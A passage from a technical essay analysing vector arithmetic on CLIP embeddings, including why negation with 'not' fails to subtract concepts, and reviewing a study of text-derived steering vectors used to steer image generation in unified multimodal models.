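Neither kind of pair has a cosine similarity near −1. Centering lowers the similarity between antonyms from 0.72 to 0.14, so most of it comes from the text mean, and the centered words point in nearly unrelated directions. Adding "dirty" to the embedding of a clean kitchen would therefore add dirt without removing cleanliness. Adding the difference between "dirty" and "clean" works much better. With a cosine of 0.14, one unit of "dirty" minus one unit of "clean" moves the embedding 0.86 towards "dirty" and 0.86 away from "clean", at least as measured by the text directions.

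The problem with "not" is more serious because centering removes much less of the similarity. After centering, a unit step along "not red" still moves 0.61 towards "red", so the edit strengthens the concept it should weaken. Subtracting "red" from "not red" gives a step that moves only 0.39 away from "red" and 0.79 perpendicular to it. Subtracting the centered embedding of "red" from the image embedding would be more direct.

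These figures help explain how adding "is not red but blue" to an image embedding can fail even after the text mean is removed. In their ruby diagram, Dhimoïla and colleagues write the caption's embedding as a text component plus "blue" minus "red", but the cosines for "not" suggest that CLIP's text encoder often doesn't subtract the negated concept. Keeping only the shared atoms may not fix this, because they describe the shared part of an embedding as a sum of atoms with nonnegative weights, which can move away from red only if some atom points away from red. The caption might still retrieve the sapphire because it mentions blue, even if it also adds a little red.

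CLIP's training may explain why "not" has little effect. Captions usually describe what a picture shows and seldom what is missing, so the text encoder can match most captions to their images without representing negation well. The test with "not" used isolated words and short phrases, so whole sentences may behave differently.

### Models that generate both text and images

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, which each use a single network to generate both text and images one token at a time. They added a vector to the network's internal activations during generation, rather than editing a finished embedding.

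The text vector for happiness was the average difference in activations across 100 pairs of sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". Image vectors were computed the same way from pairs of edited pictures. The text vector was then added during image generation, and a language model judged whether the picture had changed in the intended direction. Recovery is the text vector's success as a fraction of the image vector's.

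In UniAR's middle layers, text vectors recovered 84% of the effect of image vectors on average. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, average recovery was above 100%, but the researchers attribute this mostly to weak image vectors. Emotion, age and color transferred well from text to images, but left versus right almost completely failed, with an average recovery of 8% across the three models.

In UniAR, the average activation for happy images was more than ten times closer to the average for sad images than to the average for happy sentences. The happy-minus-sad vectors from images and from text still partly agreed, with a cosine similarity of 0.47, because the subtraction cancelled the large offset between the modalities. The similarity was as high as 0.60 for some concepts. In Emu3.5, it was close to zero for every concept except color, but text vectors still steered images.

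That last result is unlikely to carry over to CLIP. A vector added inside a generator passes through further layers, which can produce a coherent picture even when the vector is imprecise, and several different directions may produce the same visible change. A CLIP embedding is the final output of its encoder, so no later layer corrects an error in the added direction before someone compares the embedding with images or words. The generators also use the same weights for text and images, while CLIP trains two separate encoders. And the judge only had to decide whether an output had become happier or sadder, which is easier than matching a particular target image.

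Text directions can bring in unrequested changes here too. In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues built a vector from English sentences and their French translations, which differed in language but not in meaning. When they added the vector during image generation, the pictures gained mansard roofs and Art Nouveau posters, and the people in them looked more feminine.

Their use of many matched pairs is easier to apply to CLIP. One could average the difference between "a photo of a dirty X" and "a photo of a clean X" over 100 objects, which would give a direction with less noise from any one phrase. Averaging would not remove an error that all the phrases share, so one would still have to compare the result with a direction computed from pictures of clean and dirty objects.
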